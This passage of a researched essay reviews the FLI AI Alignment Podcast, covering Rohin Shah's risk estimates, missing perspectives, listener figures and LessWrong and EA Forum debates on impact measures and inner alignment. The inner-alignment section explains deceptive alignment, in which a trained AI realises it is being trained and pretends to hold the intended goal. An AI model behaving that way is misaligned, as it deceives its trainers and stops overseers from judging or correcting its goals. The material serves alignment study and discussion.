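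He was less confident about the overall case for expecting extinction. The usual arguments, he said, assume an AI that pursues its goal ruthlessly in every new situation, and he didn't see why that should happen. Evolution produced people by a process somewhat like training, yet they mostly don't behave this way. He added that the comparison also supports the opposite view, since people use contraception, which defeats evolution's "aim".

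Shah concluded that the arguments make catastrophe plausible but don't show that it is probable. He still thought the work was clearly worth doing, and compared AGI to a pan on a lit stove. You may not have proof that the pan will burn you, but you would want a good reason to think it is safe before touching it.

When Perry asked for numbers, Shah gave his standing estimate of a 5% chance of extinction from an AI pursuing the wrong goal, or 10% if people focused on the long-term future did nothing about it. If nobody tried to prevent it, he said "maybe 33%, maybe 70%". He distrusted all of these figures because the methods behind them are arbitrary. On most days he also thought that structural risks were more dangerous than misalignment, such as an economy of interacting AI systems that gradually stops serving people without any one system going wrong. He worked on alignment partly because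 one or two solutions might fix most of the problem.

Some of the change across these interviews is one researcher changing his mind. The attention to language models is better evidence about the field, because Shah was describing other people's papers and said that all of machine learning had moved the same way.

### Who was missing

Few guests doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The clearest exception was the psychologist Steven Pinker, who debated the computer scientist Stuart Russell in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). According to the published timestamps, they spent about 42 of the episode's 113 minutes on this question, so Perry did let a prominent sceptic argue at length. But Pinker doesn't build AI. Listeners did get at least some of mainstream computer scientists' view of existential risk secondhand, through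 a segment listed in the show notes for Critch's episode.

None of the 24 episodes is mainly about harms such as biased software or surveillance. The closest is Paul Scharre's March 2020 episode on autonomous weapons. A February 2020 interview on current AI policy was largely about why that policy matters for long-term risk. In November 2020, two months after the series ended, Perry interviewed Mohamed Abdalla on the FLI Podcast about how large technology companies influence universities.

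Interpretability researchers are also missing, partly because of the state of the field. In the second part of the Future of Life Institute's 2019 overview, Shah said that there was a great deal of technical work on interpretability but not much from an alignment perspective. He also warned that if developers keep fixing the faults an interpretability tool finds, they may end up with a system whose remaining faults are the ones the tool can't detect. His written review barely covered the subject because he hadn't been following it. The 2022 interview with the Amodeis probably covered it more, since Anthropic was founded to make AI systems more interpretable as well as more reliable.

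These gaps are inferred from the list, not taken from a published critic. They also have innocent explanations, since the guests depended on what interested Perry, whom FLI knew and who agreed to come. The list doesn't record who declined. Shah and Hadfield-Menell, both from CHAI, appear in six of the 11 technical episodes. Shah had spoken at FLI's 2019 conference in Puerto Rico, and Hadfield-Menell's second episode has the conference's name in its title. Jared Brown, one of the two guests on AI policy, worked for FLI.

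Perry had good reason to keep inviting Shah, though, because few people could have given him the same overview of the field. Shah had spent about 20 hours a week for six months reading other people's work, and he guessed that between 1% and 10% of the field, probably nearer 1%, was trying to follow what everyone else was doing.

### What became of the agendas

Learning from human feedback has done best and is now a routine part of training chatbots. In 2019 Shah had to explain one version with an imaginary example, in which AI assistants summarise a fantasy novel so that a person can judge the book without reading it all. By 2021 he could report that OpenAI had trained models to summarise whole books by working through them in parts.

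Researchers are still pursuing other ideas from the series. The 2025 off-switch paper continues Hadfield-Menell's work on uncertainty and deference. Irving joined the UK government's AI Security Institute, where in 2025 he and colleagues published a detailed safety argument based on debate. Interpretability, which had no episode of its own, has become a major area of alignment research. New proposals have also appeared. In April 2025, the Future of Life Institute released an interview with Steven Byrnes about making AGI safe if it works like a brain.

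Embedded agency has faded most visibly, since MIRI announced in 2024 that it was prioritizing policy and public communication over technical research. Impact measures and ambitious value learning also get much less attention than they did in 2019. Shah had doubted that impact measures would leave AI useful enough, and by 2020 he was openly pessimistic about ambitious value learning.

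## How far did it reach in effective altruism and on LessWrong?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted about 300,000 podcast listens in 2020, but that total includes everything else it released alongside the alignment interviews. The forum discussions are better evidence of who was paying attention. Most of the commenters on LessWrong already knew the research well, and one of them changed a guest's mind on a technical point. On the EA Forum, a reader of another episode restated its main argument almost correctly.

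### The audience figures

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s annual report for 2018, *Making a Difference*, gives the first count that includes the series. Lucas Perry and Ariel Conn made 20 episodes between them that year, which had 83,000 listens, nearly triple the reach of 2017. In the *FLI January 2021 Newsletter* (2021), FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said the podcast had grown by 23% in 2020.

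| Year | Listens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | roughly 30,000 | Implied by "nearly triple" |
| 2018 | 83,000 | FLI's count for two podcast series |
| 2019 | roughly 244,000 | Implied by 23% growth in 2020 |
| 2020 | about 300,000 | FLI's count for "our FLI podcast" |

The 20 episodes in 2018 averaged about 4,150 listens. Seven were part of the alignment series, which would have had about 29,000 listens if every episode had drawn the same number. This is only a rough estimate, because Conn's show was older and covered subjects with wider appeal.

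The apparent jump in 2019 is even harder to interpret. That autumn, Conn also made *Not Cool*, a climate series with 27 episodes on the Future of Life Institute's podcast page. If FLI counted those, much of the growth may have been unrelated to AI. The 2020 total seems to include alignment episodes, since Tegmark's list of that year's guests includes Steven Pinker, Stuart Russell and researchers from DeepMind and MIRI, but it also includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the geneticist George Church.

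These figures all measure listens rather than people, so someone who played ten episodes added ten, and someone who gave up after five minutes may have added one. Counts from a single platform are no better as a measure of audience. The Future of Life Institute's first alignment episode shows 72 plays on the hosting site Zencastr, which must be far below its full audience if the average that year was in the thousands.

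The podcasts were a small part of FLI's outreach by audience size. Tegmark's TED talk on AI, released in June 2018, had about 1.2 million views by the time of the annual report, and FLI's web page on the benefits and risks of AI had around 750,000 readers that year. But watching a short talk takes much less time than listening to an 85-minute interview, so these totals don't show which taught people more about alignment.

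In *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter*, Kumar (2020) listed the most popular alignment episodes of 2019 as *On Consciousness, Qualia, & Meaning* and the first part of Rohin Shah's overview of technical research, but gave no numbers for either. One was about philosophy of mind and the other surveyed research organisations, which suggests that Perry's mixture of subjects did not put listeners off.

### The April 2020 episode on LessWrong

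The Future of Life Institute cross-posted the transcript of Perry's interview with Shah and Buck Shlegeris to LessWrong. The post received about 25 comments, and Shah wrote nearly half of them.

One of the first commenters worked on impact measures, which penalise side effects. This was almost certainly Alex Turner, a doctoral student who posts as TurnTrout. Both guests had been pessimistic about the approach, and Turner agreed that nobody had a good explanation of how it would work with AGI. He kept working on it because it was clearing up confusion about why AI systems might seek power. He had also had some surprising results. In a post on the research, he wrote that an AI might avoid side effects in the short term just by preserving its ability to pursue one randomly chosen goal, an idea he would once have thought "nuts".

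The longest technical exchange began when Shah corrected himself in the comments. He had said on the podcast that, under one definition of power, an agent with extremely good beliefs never gains or loses power, but he had probably confused two ideas. If power means how well you could achieve a wide range of goals, you can lose it by doing something irreversible, even if your beliefs are accurate.

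Suppose an event has an impact on you when it changes how well you expect things to go. Then nothing could have an impact on someone who foresaw everything, because they would never revise that expectation. This strange result made Shah slightly more pessimistic about impact measures in general.

A commenter called Vika disagreed. She was almost certainly Viktoriya Krakovna, the FLI co-founder, who had developed an impact measure of her own. She argued that impact is always a change relative to some baseline, and that Shah's problem came from using the moment before the event. Her alternative was to compare what the AI does with what would have happened if it had done nothing:

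Impact of action *a* = |E[V(*a*)] − E[V(no action)]|

Here *V* is how well things go by the person's own standards, E is the expected value, and the vertical bars mean that a gain counts as much as a loss. The quantity can be more than zero even for someone who foresees everything.

Krakovna's example was a crowded bus on which one passenger steps on your foot and another steals your wallet. If, for illustration, the hurt foot counts as 1 point of harm and the stolen wallet as 5, you are 6 points worse off than before you got on. But the first passenger's impact is only 1, because you would have lost the wallet anyway. A designer who wants to penalise an AI for its own effects needs to measure that impact rather than the total change.

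Shah replied with an example about driving. If "doing nothing" means that the other drivers fall unconscious at the wheel, the result would be a huge traffic jam, so by this measure everyone who drives normally has an enormous impact on you. He thought people instead judge impact against what they expected to happen, which gives the right answer here.

Krakovna suggested imagining that the other driver had never left the garage. Shah answered that the roads would then always be empty, so ordinary traffic would count as an impact because it stops you from driving at 120 mph. Krakovna also doubted Shah's baseline, since people's expectations are hard to find out and may not be consistent. They didn't find a baseline that worked in every case, and Krakovna called it an open question whether one exists.

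Shah changed his mind about the point that started the argument. He edited his comment to say that Vika had persuaded him to rely less on his earlier intuitions. Those were about what happens to an agent, while impact measures are mainly for working out what an AI does to others.

This is good evidence that a cross-post could improve a researcher's thinking, but poor evidence of the podcast's reach. Krakovna had co-founded the organisation that made the podcast, Turner was defending his own research, and Shah was the guest. They might well have had the same argument elsewhere.

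### Corrections and misunderstandings

Another commenter had emailed Perry a list of corrections to the transcript, and FLI had made most of them. This commenter was probably one of Shlegeris's colleagues at MIRI, since they invited readers to apply for its workshops and "get in touch with us".

Some of the errors changed the meaning. Shlegeris had said it was "plausibly" a good idea for an AI to learn someone's taste in films, but the transcript had "supposedly". In a passage about deriving what people ought to do from facts about the brain, "ought facts" had become "odd facts". An expert could guess what the speaker meant, but a newcomer would probably have been lost. The commenter also found a paper that Shah had mentioned without naming, and Shah confirmed it was the right one.

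Another reader objected to the guests' pessimism about learning human values from behaviour. This reader agreed that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and mistakes, but didn't think researchers needed to find anyone's "true" goals. In this reader's view, thinking of people as having goals is useful because it helps predict what they do. An AI's moral reasoning could then be judged by the standards people already use, such as whether it is careful and considers other people.

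Shah said he completely agreed, and couldn't see what he or Shlegeris had said to contradict it. He had meant that you can't work out what an AI ought to do from facts about people alone. You also need an assumption, though it might be a very reasonable one, just as predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow requires assuming that the future will resemble the past. He quoted the relevant parts of the interview. The reader went back to the transcript and admitted to "misinterpreting what you were talking about", but still doubted that the comparison with "ought" facts was perfect.

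The objection came partly from the interview's format, in which Perry's guests moved quickly through a long review. Turner also remarked that the discussion of impact measures went by fast. The written transcript let Shah point to the exact words, which would have been much harder with audio.

Shah also used the comments to qualify one of his own answers. Shlegeris had asked for an example of the world dealing well with a high-stakes problem, and Shah had suggested biotechnology. He now wrote that he didn't think biosecurity was as good as it should be, but that he had been impressed that dangerous research and weapons programmes had not yet caused a catastrophic accident, assuming that COVID-19 had a natural origin. When someone proposed a bet on that assumption, he said he hadn't looked into it and had no opinion.

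### Inner alignment on the EA Forum

Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, had helped introduce the term "inner alignment" in 2019. His interview with Perry, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, came out on 1 July 2020 and runs for an hour and 37 minutes.

Outer alignment means that the goal developers train an AI on is what people want. If the goal leaves something out, a powerful AI may push whatever is missing to an extreme. Inner alignment means that the trained AI has adopted that goal. It may instead have picked up a different one that happened to earn good scores in training.

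On the EA Forum, one reader called the episode "particularly informative", said it had improved their understanding of inner alignment, and wrote out the argument to check it. To do well in training, an AI needs a good model of the world, which may be good enough for it to realise it is being trained. Training might also produce an AI that plans towards a goal of its own. The reader thought this goal would probably be wrong, because only one of the many possible goals is right. A sufficiently intelligent AI with a wrong goal would then work out what its trainers wanted and do it, so they couldn't judge its goal from its good behaviour.

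The reader added that the wrong goal would probably still be related to the right one, because early in training the AI would be too simple to pretend, and one with an unrelated goal would score badly. This sensible qualification weakens the argument from counting goals. Training doesn't choose a goal at random, so you can't judge how likely a bad result is from the number of bad goals alone.

The reply, evidently from Hubinger, said this was a good description of deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to have the right goal. The reader had mistaken this case, the most worrying one, for the whole problem of inner alignment. That problem includes any trained system that is working towards a different goal from the one it was trained on, whether or not it deceives anyone.

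Shah's 2021 example of an inner alignment failure, the video-game AI that ignored the coin, involved no deception. Under the stricter definition in the EA Forum reply, it would count as one only if the AI was internally searching for ways to achieve a goal rather than just following a habit.

The reader also guessed that no existing AI had attempted this kind of deception. The respondent agreed that there were no good examples in 2020. It was less clear whether anyone had seen other inner alignment failures. Researchers had seen many systems go wrong in unfamiliar situations, but couldn't tell whether those systems were pursuing goals internally.

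This exchange is the most direct evidence that the podcast taught someone a difficult idea. But it concerns one reader, who already knew enough to write a fairly technical summary, and the final correction came from the forum rather than the interview.

### Comparison with the other podcasts

An 80,000 Hours episode from the same month drew far more discussion. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), published on 9 July, is an interview about whether the traditional case for AI risk holds up. Shah and Shlegeris had argued about much the same question in April. Garfinkel then invited questions on the EA Forum in *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode*, and the thread reached 140 comments.

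That is more than five times as many as the April episode had on LessWrong, but the comparison favours Garfinkel because his thread was an AMA ("ask me anything") and he said he would probably answer most of the questions posted that week. He also welcomed questions about which causes effective altruists should prioritise, a topic that far more people on that forum could discuss than the right baseline for an impact measure. Even so, he opened the thread partly because an earlier one had made him think it might be useful, so there was already some demand to discuss the interview.

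AXRP's transcripts attracted the same sort of close reading as Perry's. When Daniel Filan interviewed Krakovna about side effects, one LessWrong reader worried that her measure might still allow an AI to seek power. Reading on, they found that the interview partly dealt with this and that Krakovna raised the problem herself at the end. The two podcasts seem to have served a similar purpose for this kind of specialist.

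### Other routes to an audience

Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* was an obvious way for the podcast to reach researchers. He started it in 2018 to summarise new alignment research each week, and it had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. Perry told his listeners in April 2020 that he highly recommended the newsletter. It is less clear how many of the newsletter's readers found the podcast through it.

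Guests' employers also gave the series some publicity. CHAI, Shah's research centre at Berkeley, posted a short notice with a link to his episode, *Rohin Shah Featured on AI Alignment Podcast* (2018). The notice mistakenly credits the podcast to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford instead of the similarly named Future of Life Institute, which produced it.

Course reading lists, citations and surveys of how people entered the field would be more useful than any of this. A listen shows only that someone played an episode, but a course organiser who assigns one thinks it is worth students' time, and a researcher who names one in a survey is saying it mattered to them.

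The listener reviews that the Future of Life Institute chose to display on its podcast page are all favourable. Three reviewers praise Perry by name, and one of them reports learning something new each time. No reviewer mentions the alignment series. Some of the reviews also appear, with dates, on Apple Podcasts. The one that praises a "science-smart interviewer" is from January 2023, when Gus Docker was already the host, so it may not be about Perry.

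The most informative review on Apple Podcasts dates from June 2020. The reviewer had told other people about every episode they had heard, and began "contributing to FLI" after one of them, which probably means donating. FLI's page has a shortened version that leaves out both details.
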